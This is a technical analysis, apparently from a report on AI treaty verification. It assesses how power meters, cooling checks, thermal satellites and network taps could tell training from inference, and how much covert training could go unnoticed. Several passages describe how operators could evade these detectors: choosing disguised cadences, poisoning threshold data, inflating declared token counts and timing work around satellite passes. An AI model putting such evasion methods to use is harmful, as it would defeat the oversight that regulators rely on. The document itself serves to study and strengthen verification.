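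Their method also shows why temperature is hard to use outside a laboratory. They let the GPU cool to 28 °C before each recording, because heat left from one job would have changed the readings for the next. A GPU in a data centre is usually still warm from its last job, and its temperature also depends on the coolant and on the machines around it. An operator could also change the GPU's temperature by adjusting the cooling, without changing the job.

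### What slow readings keep

A slow meter still records a site's total energy use accurately. Its readings show when a new hall starts operating, how many hours a day the site is busy, and whether its load stays level for weeks. They also show that a site is still operating if it draws several megawatts after its operator has declared it closed.

The utility's figure can be too low if the site generates some of its own power, because that electricity doesn't pass through the utility's meter. At the AI company xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines when the company had permits for 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

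The cooling system offers a check on this, because the heat it removes is nearly the same whether the electricity comes from the grid or from a turbine. A verifier with access to the water loop can calculate the heat as

heat per second = water flow × 4,186 × temperature rise,

with the flow in kilograms a second and the rise in degrees Celsius. If the water warms by 10 degrees on its way through the example site, an average load of 6.4 megawatts needs a flow of about 150 kilograms a second. A larger flow at the same temperature rise would mean that the site uses more power than its bills show. Like the bills, though, the result gives the amount of power and says nothing about the job.

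Sudden stops are better evidence of training. When one GPU fails in a synchronous training run, all the others have to stop. The run that produced Meta's largest Llama 3 model used 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours (cited in Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser 2026, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*). A failure at a serving site usually stops only the copy of the model on the affected machines.

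Suppose a failure leaves the example site's GPUs idle for five minutes, drawing about 72 watts each. A 15-minute reading that contains the whole stop would fall from 6.4 to about 4.5 megawatts, which is easy to notice. An hourly reading would fall only to 5.9 megawatts, and a one-minute stop would barely change it. A verifier with 15-minute readings could therefore count the longer stops of a dominant training run.

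Grid faults cause similar drops. Mughees and colleagues report 26 drops of more than 100 megawatts each at large computing loads in Texas between 2023 and 2025. The verifier can rule out many of these by checking whether other sites on the same line dropped at the same moment. A harder problem is an operator who keeps the GPUs busy with filler computation or other jobs during a stop, because the meter then records no drop.

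### Day and night

Inference draws less power at night, when most users are asleep. Mughees and colleagues describe strong daily and weekly patterns in its load, with occasional surges around particular events. The inference site that Wilkins and colleagues simulated had the same daily cycle. Mughees and colleagues describe training as a large, steady load at the hourly resolution that grid planners use, because a run keeps thousands of GPUs near their rated power for days or months.

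At a site that does one job for users in one region, a flat load would mean training and a daily cycle would mean serving. But a flat load can also come from serving, because operators have a strong financial reason to avoid a daily cycle: a GPU costs almost as much to own when it is idle as when it is busy.

Operators usually fill the quiet hours with batch work, meaning requests whose answers can wait until the next morning. Mughees and colleagues note that operators generally can't delay live requests without making the service worse, but they can delay batch work. If live requests draw 6 megawatts at midday and 3 at night, an operator with enough batch work can add 3 megawatts of it at night to hold the load at 6 around the clock. Having users in several time zones also evens out the load. If demand exceeds what the GPUs can handle, the site may run near its limit day and night even without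 batch work. In the year-long simulations by Vercellino and colleagues, the serving site came closer to its rated power than the training site did.

A flat load could also come from serving by day and training by night. The meter would record the same 6 megawatts as with batch work, so the flat curve doesn't show whether the facility runs training or batch work at night.

A training site can show a daily cycle too. Cooling equipment uses more electricity on hot afternoons, and Mughees and colleagues calculate that cooling and electrical losses make up about 9% to 17% of an efficient site's energy use. The weather alone could therefore add a cycle of a few percent. A researcher who starts jobs in the morning and lets them finish overnight would add a larger one.

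Load curves are still useful for checking a specific claim. If an operator declares that a site only answers live questions from customers in one country, a load that stays flat for a month contradicts the declaration. The verifier can ask what ran at night and request the batch job records, but can't tell from the curve whether those records are true.

### Estimating capacity from cooling equipment

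Satellites give a verifier a way to estimate a site's size without any records from the operator or the utility. Large AI data centres produce so much heat that most have rows of cooling units outside the building or on its roof. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, uses these units to estimate how much power the servers inside could use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the calculation:

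server power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch's researchers estimate each cooling unit's capacity from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. They need images in which a pixel covers 30 centimetres or less to count the fans.

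At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow that corresponds to about 212 megawatts. Epoch knew the actual cooling capacity in only one other case, and its estimate was close there too. When it compared its results with other reference values, such as the number of chips, they were between 77% and 118% of the reference. The researchers adjusted the model using these reference values, so the error at a new site is probably larger than this range suggests. They expect an estimate of server power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

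The method fails if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch's researchers at first mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The model doesn't cover standard Amazon data centres because they have no obvious cooling fans outside, though they can hold tens of thousands of chips.

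The result is also the most that a site's cooling could handle, which may be more than the site is using. The Federation of American Scientists report notes that an image shows the fans but not how fast they turn. For Colossus, it gives Epoch's range as roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, which includes the published figure of 300 but is too wide to reveal a hidden tenth of the site.

Satellites are better at tracking construction. In April 2025, the company building a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. Epoch combines such images with permits and company statements, and estimates that its database covers about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity as of November 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 78%. Cooling equipment helps analysts find a large site, but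 they often can't tell from it which company uses the site, let alone what for.

### Heat seen from orbit

Unlike ordinary satellite images, which record reflected sunlight, thermal infrared images record the heat that surfaces give off, so they can show whether equipment is running. Their main limit has been resolution. *Partial recovery of meter-scale surface weather* (2026) describes ECOSTRESS, an instrument on the International Space Station that has a resolution of 70 metres and returns to the same place about every four days. Landsat's thermal images have a resolution of about 100 metres, according to SatVu's *High resolution thermal data from space*. The Ajman site, with a planned footprint of 100,000 square metres, would fill about ten pixels in a Landsat thermal image and about twenty in an ECOSTRESS image.

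SatVu, a London company, sells thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres, which would cover the same site with about 8,000 pixels. In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, which draws about 700 megawatts according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. In the image, some rooftop chillers and transformers are warm and others are not, which SatVu interprets as active and dormant parts of the site.

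Thermal satellite coverage is still limited. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the Rockdale image came from the company's first satellite, HotSat-1, whose camera later failed. The second satellite launched in March 2026 and began regular operation in June. The ESA page on the project describes a planned group of satellites that would measure any building several times a day. Until that group exists, one satellite can't follow a site's daily cycle, and an operator who knows its orbit could schedule work around its passes.

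SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) plausibly claims that thermal images show when a new site starts running. Epoch's researchers sometimes use thermal video from drones for the same purpose. SatVu's bolder promise to investors, oversight "24/7, regardless of weather", is hard to accept because clouds block thermal infrared.

Measuring the ground reveals much less than measuring the equipment. *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) reports on 13 years of thermal satellite images of 12 data centres near Tokyo. By day, the ground at the sites was about 2 °C cooler after the data centres opened, because their roofs reflect more sunlight than the fields they replaced. At night, when heat from the servers should stand out most, the change directly over the buildings was negligible. In dry and continental climates,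 some night-time warming appeared during construction, before the servers were installed. An earlier study had reported average warming of about 2 °C, reaching up to 10 kilometres away, but by the new study's calculations this would take 6 to 43 times more heat than the sites can release.

Some operators could hide the heat underwater. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could put 100,000 H100s on the seabed, where they would release 150 to 200 megawatts of heat. They think a satellite would be unlikely to detect it except in shallow, calm water, although ships laying the cables would be easier to notice.

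None of this satellite work claims to tell training from inference. SatVu's material for investors covers start dates, active cooling equipment and the share of a site in use. The Federation of American Scientists report concludes that ordinary images can't show what the computers are doing, and leaves thermal images to future research. Better resolution would not solve the problem, because a bitcoin mine, a training cluster and a serving site that draw the same power release the same heat. A thermal image can show that a hall is running when its operator has declared it empty, but an inspector would still have to find out what the machines are doing.

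## Jobs that blur the line between training and inference

Rules like the draft treaty depend on a job's purpose, particularly whether it changes a model's parameters. Sensors detect only when GPUs compute, wait and exchange data. This timing usually indicates the job's purpose, and the detectors described so far rely on that. But some jobs have the same timing as training without producing a model, and much of the work in modern training is ordinary text generation.

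### Loads that imitate the schedule

Kimpson and colleagues tested how a site meter's readings would mislead a verifier about jobs that only resemble training. Instead of relying on their path-tracking score alone, they used three classifiers: a simple sum of signal features, a logistic regression, and a random forest modelled on Rahman and Tajdari's. All three separated simulated training from simulated inference perfectly. They then set each classifier to a 1% false-alarm rate and ran it on control loads, which are simulated jobs of known type, using 200 five-minute recordings of each.

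| Control load | Trains a model? | Recordings scored as training |
|---|---|---|
| A full training step whose result the software throws away | No | 100% |
| Forward and backward passes only, with almost no dip between steps | No | 97–100% |
| A repeating calculation unrelated to AI | No | 100% |
| A GPU's power controller switching up and down | No | 100% |
| Inference requests arriving in a regular rhythm | No | 100% |
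| Irregular asynchronous training | Yes | 47–100% |

Some of these results follow directly from the simulation's design. It generates the run with discarded updates from the same formula as honest training, so no detector could tell the two apart. The researchers argue more generally that a detector's result depends only on the recording, so two jobs that produce the same kind of recording get the same result. A faster sensor doesn't help here, because the run with discarded updates still performs the optimizer update that a current probe picks up. This case matters little in practice, since an operator gains nothing by imitating the training it wants to hide.

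The other four loads matter more because an honest site could produce something like them. Kimpson and colleagues measured a power-controller cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second on an A100 whenever the card's load varied. But the simulated loads are probably harsher tests than real ones. Controllers on separate cards aren't synchronized, so at a large site their combined cycle should be small compared with that of a synchronous run. The simulated requests arrive 0.9 times a second, while the fastest cycle that Wang and colleagues measured on GPUs serving language models repeated 0.4 times a second. The table therefore shows which features of a recording trigger the classifiers, but a verifier can't use it to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

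Gravitational-wave researchers have the same problem with their instruments, and they discard any signal at a frequency their equipment is known to produce. A verifier could keep a list of such frequencies for each site. Kimpson and colleagues point out that an operator who knew the list could move its training cadence to one of the ignored frequencies.

The simulated asynchronous run trained a model, but its step rate drifted widely and its steps were irregularly timed. The sum of features identified it as training in 59% of recordings, the logistic regression in 47% and the random forest in all of them. However, the forest also flagged every recording of the five non-training loads, so it may label as training anything unlike the inference it learned from. The simulated run still followed a single clock, though an erratic one. Real asynchronous training has no shared clock, so it should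 be harder to detect with a site meter.

### Training that consists mostly of inference

Developers now do much of their post-training with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a batch of problems, a checker scores them, and an update makes the better answers more likely. The model then writes the next batch with its new parameters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers use a version with automatically checkable answers for tasks such as mathematics and code. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) divides each round into generation, scoring and learning phases. Only the learning phase has a backward pass.

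Published figures for the share of time spent generating answers range from about half to more than nine tenths. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 91% for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model when answers were limited to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when that limit was doubled. *SortedRL* (2026) estimates that generation can take 70% of computing resources at the 16,000-token limit. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found at least 50% in a small run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four GPUs. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) measured 49% with fairly short answers and 58% with longer ones.

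Most of these researchers were proposing ways to speed up generation, so they had reason to study cases where it is slow. Still, generation's share clearly rises with output length, and models that reason at length before answering produce very long outputs. For those models, 80% or more is believable.

The share of arithmetic is much lower than the share of time. Generating a token takes one forward pass, while learning from it takes about three times as much computation. If the run uses each generated token once, generation accounts for

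1 / (1 + 3) = 25%

of the arithmetic, even if it occupies 80% of the GPUs. A generating GPU would then do arithmetic at a twelfth of the speed of one that is learning, which is plausible because memory speed limits decode. The proportions change if the developer throws away many answers or learns from the same ones repeatedly.

### One run, three sensors

Rahman and Tajdari, Gargiulo and Kulp, and Kimpson and colleagues all left reinforcement learning out of their tests, so we have to infer how their sensors would respond to such a run from its parts.

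Suppose the example site of 10,000 GPUs trains a 70-billion-parameter model this way. Of its 1,250 eight-GPU servers, 1,000 generate answers and 250 update the model. Both groups work at the same time, so the generating servers use a slightly older version of the model than the one being updated.

A *site meter* records the sum of the two groups. The 2,000 updating GPUs each dip by 210 watts, so the total swings by 0.42 megawatts, about once a second if they exchange gradients that often. If the generating GPUs average half their rated power, all the GPUs together draw about 4.1 megawatts, and the swing is about a tenth of that.

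Whether the meter can detect that rhythm depends on how the other 8,000 GPUs behave. Kimpson and colleagues model serving power as fluctuating with a standard deviation of 40% of its peak. If all the generating GPUs fluctuated together, the standard deviation of their total power would be about 2.2 megawatts, which would probably hide the rhythm. If each of the 1,000 servers runs its own copy of the model and fluctuates independently, that falls to about 70 kilowatts, and the rhythm should be easy to find. Separate copies are more likely for a model of this size.

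However, the updating GPUs may exchange gradients much less often than once a second. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) reports that the update phase took 104 to 115 seconds for a 14-billion-parameter model on 64 H200s. If the GPUs accumulate gradients over the whole phase and pool them only at the end, the dip comes about once every two minutes, a frequency far below the range the tracker searches.

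Many runs instead use all their GPUs for generation and then all of them for the update. *RollPacker* (2025) explains that the update can't begin until generation finishes, so a few very long answers leave many GPUs waiting. In the runs that *History Rhymes* describes, the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase. *SortedRL* reports that one generation phase typically takes 15 to 20 minutes with a 32-billion-parameter model. If generation took 16 minutes and the update four, the example site would draw about 3.5 megawatts at first, less as GPUs finished, and about 6.3 megawatts during the update. A meter with one reading a minute could follow that cycle, but about half of the tracker's five-minute windows would contain only generation. A verifier might do better to look for the 20-minute cycle itself, though other batch work could also produce one.

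A *current probe*'s reading depends on which GPU the verifier clamps it to. On an updating GPU it should record the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer update, and Gargiulo and Kulp's detector would probably flag any window that contains a complete update. On a generating GPU it would record decode, which neither of the forest detectors in Kimpson's single-GPU tests flagged as training. With four in five GPUs generating, a probe on a random GPU would point to inference 80% of the time, and the chance that ten random probes all land on generating GPUs is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. An operator who knows which GPUs have probes can assign those GPUs to generation.

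A *network tap* would record gradients moving both ways among the 250 updating servers, 140 gigabytes for each exchange if every server held its own copy of the model. Each generating server would send far less data, about 480 kilobytes a second, assuming Sarbakysh and Moskvin's maximum of 10,000 tokens a second per GPU and six bytes per token for the text and the probability the model gave it.

Traffic to the generating servers is more revealing. After each update, every generating server needs the new parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes. If the run updates the model every ten minutes, each server receives an average of 230 megabytes a second, although it only runs inference. A server that answers customers doesn't need to reload its whole model every ten minutes. A verifier could therefore use these repeated, one-way transfers to link the generating servers to the training run, which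 power readings can't do. This evidence is weaker if the operator trains with LoRA, since the updating servers then need to send only the small set of added parameters.

A check on the chip's memory could also reveal this link. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a verifier might detect training by monitoring whether the parameters in memory keep changing, and estimates that a working method is less than three years away. The parameters on a generating server change with every new version, even though its GPUs never calculate a gradient. The same document rejects a simpler test, checking the precision of the numbers a chip works with, because developers also train large models in low-precision formats.

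### Other jobs between the two classes

Several other common jobs give readings that don't match their legal or practical purpose. The last column is inferred from how the detectors treated similar work, except for the asynchronous run, which was in the simulation above.

| Job | Physical signal | Class a detector would probably choose |
|---|---|---|
| Writing synthetic training data | Decode, as on any busy server | Inference |
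| Bulk offline inference | Prefill and decode, sometimes in a regular cycle | Inference from a card probe, possibly training from a site meter |
| Prefill-only servers | Sustained heavy arithmetic and large one-way data transfers | Either, depending on the detector's examples |
| Fine-tuning below a legal threshold | The same as other training on the same GPUs | Training |
| Asynchronous training | Normal training on each GPU, with partly cancelling swings across the site | Training from a card probe, uncertain from a site meter |

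Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model, often a smaller one, on the outputs of another. A site that only generates the data has the physical signature of inference, and a detector that labels its computing as inference is correct. The training happens later, perhaps in another building or country. If the second model trains while the first is still generating data, the site resembles the reinforcement-learning example.

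During reinforcement learning, a model generates text that developers usually discard after each update. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) treats the text from the whole run as another record of what the model learned, alongside its parameters. If a second model can learn the same skills from this text, as the title claims, an operator could carry the results of a run to another site as ordinary text. A verifier who checks outgoing traffic only for finished models would miss the transfer.

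Bulk offline inference can be mistaken for training. An operator might run a million documents through a model overnight, or test a new model on a large set of questions. Kimpson and colleagues warn that such jobs can repeat the same passes and data transfers in step, and a site meter may pick up the cycle. Decode on an individual card should still look like inference. A verifier who measures both the site and individual cards could use the card readings to check an alarm from the site meter, unless the job is mostly prefill.

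A detector can correctly identify permitted fine-tuning as training and still give the verifier a misleading alarm. At the per-chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume for sixteen H100s, 1,000 of these chips would take about 27 hours to reach the draft treaty's limit for permitted fine-tuning, 10^23 FLOP, and 11 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, where its ban on all training begins. A permitted fine-tuning job and a banned training run on the same chips could produce identical power curves for the first 27 hours. Kimpson and colleagues say that telling which run a power rhythm belongs to, and how large the run is, requires measuring total energy, which is a weak check.

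### What the categories should mean

Existing rules and physical detectors separate training from inference differently. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cites Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, an explanatory passage that counts computing meant to improve a model before its release as training, including synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Generating answers during reinforcement learning probably counts too. Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether fine-tuning counted.

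Whether generation counts as training compute could decide whether a model crosses a regulatory threshold. Suppose a developer uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model entirely by reinforcement learning, and a quarter of that goes to generation. A regulator who counts only the updates gets 0.9 × 10^25, below the 10^25 FLOP threshold at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, while one who follows the recital also counts generation and gets a total above it. In the example run, a power-based detector would label 8,000 GPUs as doing inference, although the European rule probably counts their work as training.

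One response is to keep the two classes and decide where mixed jobs belong. Rahman and Tajdari do this when they reduce the governance question to whether a GPU is being used for training. This approach lets regulators leave ordinary serving alone, and it suits the largest conventional training runs, which are also the easiest to detect. For mixed jobs, a regulator could count everything that contributes to a weight update as part of the training run. The verifier would then need to know which machines work together, and network connections are more useful for finding this out than the power draw of each GPU.

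*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the boundary between training and inference may stop being reliable as developers gain more capability from extra computing at inference time and from fine-tuning finished models. Telling the two apart also depends on their physical signatures staying different. *Beyond Training* (2026) proposes governing inference as well, alongside hardware and export controls. It reviews twenty mechanisms and finds that commercial platforms already have many of the necessary tools, but that these tools provide much weaker coverage of capable operators who don't cooperate.

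Regulators could also define a regulated activity by its total computing, whether it is used for training or inference. Heim and colleagues call this measurement *compute accounting*. A cloud company multiplies the speed of a customer's rented chips by the hours of use and an assumed utilization rate. The total is an upper limit on the size of any single job, so the verifier doesn't have to classify any job, mixed or not.

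Ordinary serving also uses a great deal of computing. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the example site could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours and 10^25 in 12 days. If the treaty's ban applied to total computing, it would shut down every large AI service. A total works better as a trigger for registration or closer inspection, but the inspector would still have to find out what the chips were doing.

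The remaining approach is to ask operators to declare their jobs and compare the readings with the declaration. In the version Heim and colleagues describe, a cloud company would first list the hardware set-ups large enough to train a frontier model, record known jobs on them, and use the recordings to set thresholds or build a classifier. It would then check the identity of customers who rent that hardware, collect their declarations, and investigate further when the classifier is unsure. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Kimpson's single-GPU detector, which learns only the declared work, uses the same idea.

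Declarations suit mixed jobs better than a choice between training and inference does, because the verifier can check several specific claims. An operator who declares the example run would have to say which servers generate outputs and which update the model, how often the generating servers receive new parameters, and how long the run will last. If a cluster declared as generating starts exchanging gradients, that contradicts the declaration, even if the site as a whole already counts as training.

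A dishonest operator would choose a declaration that fits the sensor readings. It could describe a forbidden training run as permitted fine-tuning, which gives the same readings, or declare a long run as a series of short ones. To catch this, the verifier needs evidence about the data and models, such as the samples that Baker and colleagues would take from the network and recompute. Physical readings would still limit what the operator could falsely declare, since a training cluster can't plausibly pass for a server that answers chat messages.

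## How much training could go unnoticed over days and weeks

Most published detection rates are for a single window of seconds or minutes. A verifier has days or weeks of recordings to inform larger decisions, such as whether to send inspectors to a site. Longer recordings produce more false alarms, but they also contain more evidence of any real training run.

### False alarms at the scale of a site

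Rahman and Tajdari's chip-sensor classifier wrongly flags 3.06% of 30-second windows without training as training, or about 88 a day on a GPU that only runs inference. A site with 10,000 such GPUs would produce about 880,000 false flags a day, roughly ten every second.

These averages hold whether or not errors in neighbouring windows are related, but the pattern of errors differs. If the errors are independent, each GPU gets about 88 false flags scattered over the day. If the classifier keeps misclassifying certain jobs, a few GPUs are falsely flagged every 30 seconds and the rest almost never. Rahman and Tajdari report one pooled rate, which fits either pattern.

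Bayes' rule gives the share of flags that are right:

share right = d × p / (d × p + a × (1 − p))

Here d is the detection rate (98.9%), a is the false-alarm rate (3.06%), and p is the share of all windows that contain training.

| Windows that contain training | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% |

If ten of the 10,000 GPUs train in secret, the classifier correctly flags about 28,500 windows a day, and the verifier has to find them among 880,000 false flags. The false-alarm rate would have to fall thirtyfold, to about 0.1%, with no loss of detection, for half of the flags to be correct.

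### What repeated flags add

Under the same rule, each flag multiplies the odds that a GPU is training by d / a, or about 32. If the verifier initially thinks one GPU in 10,000 is training, one flag raises the odds to only about 1 in 300. Four flags in a row, which take two minutes, raise them to about 100 to 1 in favour of training.

That calculation is valid only if the classifier's errors in different windows are independent. A classifier that misreads a job once will probably misread the same job again 30 seconds later, in which case four flags provide little more evidence than one.

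Kimpson's single-GPU monitor, which raises an alarm after three flags in five windows, has the same limit. If errors were independent and occurred at Rahman and Tajdari's rate, 0.027% of five-window groups would contain three or more false flags, giving a site of 10,000 GPUs about 1,600 false alarms a day. Kimpson measured one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one GPU, which would mean about 27,000 a day across the site. That estimate is based on a single event, so the true rate could be far lower or several times higher. The exact rule made little difference in Kimpson's test. Every version from two flags in three windows to five in five caught all 188 hidden episodes, with at most two false alarms during decode and four while the GPU was idle.

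A verifier could also look for many GPUs flagged at the same time, since a large training run uses thousands at once. But a large inference service runs the same software on thousands of GPUs too, so a classifier that mistakes one of them for training may mistake them all.

### A running total for a site meter

A site meter avoids part of this problem because it produces one recording for the whole site. But the detector built by Kimpson, Baker and Graham tests five-minute windows, so at a 1% false-alarm rate it would still raise about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows in a test that lets the verifier watch for as long as it likes.

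The test first turns each window's score into a p-value, which measures how unusual the score would be at an innocent site. It does this by comparing the score with those of 5,000 simulated windows without a large training run:

p = (1 + number of innocent windows that score at least as high) / 5,001

It then converts the p-value into a factor,

e = 1 / (2√p),

and multiplies a running total, which starts at 1, by that factor. The verifier raises an alarm when the total first passes 1,000.

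A window that scores higher than all 5,000 innocent windows multiplies the total by about 35, so two in a row are enough for an alarm. A window in the top 1% multiplies it by 5, and one at the edge of the top quarter leaves it unchanged. A window with a middling score cuts the total to about 70%, and one with the lowest possible score halves it.

The threshold is 1,000 because the running total at an innocent site has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever reaching it. At such a site, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the factor averages 1, so the running total behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one coin and plays a fair game. The mathematician Jean Ville showed in 1939 that such a gambler's chance of ever reaching 1,000 coins is at most one in a thousand. In 2,000 simulated innocent days, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent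 with that limit.

Kimpson and colleagues tried the test on 200 simulated runs, each a day long, that used the strongest disguise they had found. It varies the work in each training step and hides 73% of single windows. The test flagged 44% of the runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% after a day. When the runs used a weaker version of the disguise, which hides 55% of single windows, the test flagged 68% within an hour, 95% within three hours and all within six.

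Accumulating the evidence also makes an alarm more believable. Suppose one site in a thousand hides a training run with the strongest disguise. With an 87% chance of catching it in a day and a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 47% of alarms would be right, which is a rate inspectors could work with.

### The runs that get away

The test did not flag the remaining 13% of the runs during the day, and more time would not help much. For 25 of them, the running total does not grow on average, so the test would probably never flag them, even if they continued for months. The total grows in the long run only if the geometric mean of the run's p-values is below 0.25, which roughly means that its windows typically score in the top quarter of windows with no training.

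Whether a run goes undetected depends strongly on its cadence. With the strongest disguise, the detector caught only 1% to 7% of windows from runs at about 0.9 to 1.3 steps a second. In 15 of the 200 runs it caught 2% of windows or fewer, compared with the 1% it would flag at an innocent site. The researchers drew the cadences at random between 0.5 and 1.5 steps a second, so about 80 runs should fall in the difficult range. If all the missed runs are among them, nearly a third of the runs in that range went undetected. The study assumes an operator who knows the detector, and such an operator would try to choose a cadence in that range, so the overall miss rate of 13% probably understates the share of runs a well-informed operator could hide.

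The disguise limits how much training could go unnoticed, because it takes 93% more computing to learn as much. The example site of 10,000 GPUs could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours of undisguised training. With the disguise, the same amount of learning would take about 54 hours. The test flags three quarters of the runs within six hours, when the operator has done about a ninth of the training. An operator still undetected after the first day would need only about 30 more hours to finish.

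### Where the running total can mislead

The one-in-a-thousand guarantee assumes that the p-values of innocent windows are independent. Kimpson and colleagues found that it held at their simulated site, but warn that false alarms at a real site could be more closely related, for example because the same background load runs for weeks.

A permitted fine-tuning job could set off a false alarm within an hour. Suppose the job has a faint rhythm that puts every window at the edge of the top 5% of innocent scores. One such window means little, but each multiplies the total by about 2.2, so the total passes 1,000 after nine windows, or 45 minutes. Calibrating the test on recordings from the site would include any lasting background in what counts as normal, but a job that starts after the calibration could still set off a false alarm.

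A long innocent period makes later training slower to detect. The factor averages 1 only because of a few very large values, so the typical total at an innocent site falls by about 18% with every window. After twelve hours it would be around a trillionth, and a training run that starts then has to raise it by fifteen powers of ten instead of three. An undisguised run could do that in ten windows if each of them outscored all the innocent ones. A well-disguised run might take far longer than the published results suggest, because the runs in those results were already training when the test began. The verifier could restart the total every day, but each restart brings another one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, which works out to about one every three years at each site.

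An operator who tampers with the data used to set the detector's alarm threshold could hide some training for as long as the verifier keeps using that threshold. In Kimpson's single-GPU study, slipping 18 five-second windows of training (90 seconds in total) into the 340 windows that set the threshold cut detection of one hidden run from 100% to zero. In that run, training shared the GPU with declared serving.

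### The argument from energy per token

All of these tests look for the pattern of training. A verifier could instead check whether a site has used more energy than its declared work needs. Rahman and Tajdari argue for this on the grounds that training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much energy as inference on them, because of the backward pass.

The factor of three is correct for the arithmetic, but it compares training on a text with reading the same text, and much of the energy in serving goes into writing. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that each generated token added about 1.72 joules and that prefill, the reading stage, contributed very little to the total.

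The reinforcement-learning run described earlier allows a rough comparison of the energy used to write a token and to train on it, because the model there does each once per token. The GPUs generating tokens took up 80% of the site and ran at about half their rated power, while those updating the model took up 20% and ran at about 90%. The ratio of their energy use is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 to 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.40 to 0.18. On those figures, writing a token takes more than twice as much energy as training on it, so a site that trains on existing text could use less energy per token than one that answers questions.

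The energy needed to serve a token varies. In *Towards Green AI* (2026), one coding model's average energy per token rose 64.5%, from 5.22 to 8.59 joules, when prompts were longer and answers stayed about the same length. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports that the energy per request also depends on how the serving system groups requests. A verifier who relied on one standard figure for energy per token could mistake a change in how customers use a model for hidden training.

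Even if the verifier knows how much energy each token should take, it also has to know how many tokens the site served. Suppose an operator spends a tenth of the site's energy on hidden training and claims to have served 11% more tokens than it did. The energy per claimed token would then match the expected figure. A network tap at the edge of the site could count the text that leaves, but the operator could send out meaningless text that took almost no energy to produce. The verifier would have to recompute samples of the text to confirm that the declared model produced them.

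### What total energy can rule out

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* starts from a verifier who has solved that problem. The paper assumes a perfect meter and proof that the declared work really ran, then asks how much other work could hide in the same energy reading. Its model of a chip's power is

P = r × F + P₀,

where F is the number of operations a second, r is the energy each operation takes, and P₀ is the power the chip draws for everything else. The meter shows only P. Many cheap operations and a few expensive ones can give the same reading, so the verifier can't calculate F without knowing r.

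The operator has a lot of control over r. On an A100, the team measured energy use from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, for multiplying zeros in a low-precision format, to 19.5, for high-precision numbers chosen to use a lot of energy. The number format alone changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, and the data values changed it by a further factor of 1.9.

If the verifier can confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. The operator can then run the declared work on cheap data while the verifier has to allow for expensive data, and spend the difference on hidden work. Two limits apply. If the declared work takes up a share h of the chip's capacity, the hidden work can't exceed

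- 2.14 × h + 0.26, because of the energy available, or
- 2 × (1 − h), because of the time left over.

Both limits are relative to the work the chip could have done over the whole period in the declared format. The 0.26 comes from an uncertainty of about 41 watts in P₀, and the 2 comes from the A100 running 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The operator can do the most unnoticed training where the limits meet, at h = 0.42, which gives the worst case of 116%.

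That figure overstates how much an operator could hide. It assumes that each hidden operation uses only as much energy as multiplying by zero, which contributes nothing to training, and it allows 8-bit numbers, which the researchers don't consider workable for training a frontier model from scratch. If the hidden work has to use 16-bit numbers, the limit falls to 66%. When the team ran pairs of jobs that used the same energy, the dishonest job hid between 19% and 41% of the chip's capacity. The calculated limit for the setting that hid 41% was 72%.

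The verifier can lower the limit further by adding checks and assumptions. The last column below applies each limit to all 10,000 GPUs at the example site, at the speed Scher and colleagues assume for an H100.

| What the verifier can rely on, each row adding to the last | Most hidden computing, as a share of capacity | Time to hide 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the declared work | 116% | 1 day |
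| The energy of the declared work, from rerunning it | 34% | 3.4 days |
| Hidden work costs as much energy as real language-model layers | 7.1% | 16 days |
| The chip is never cold during the period | 5.9% | 20 days |

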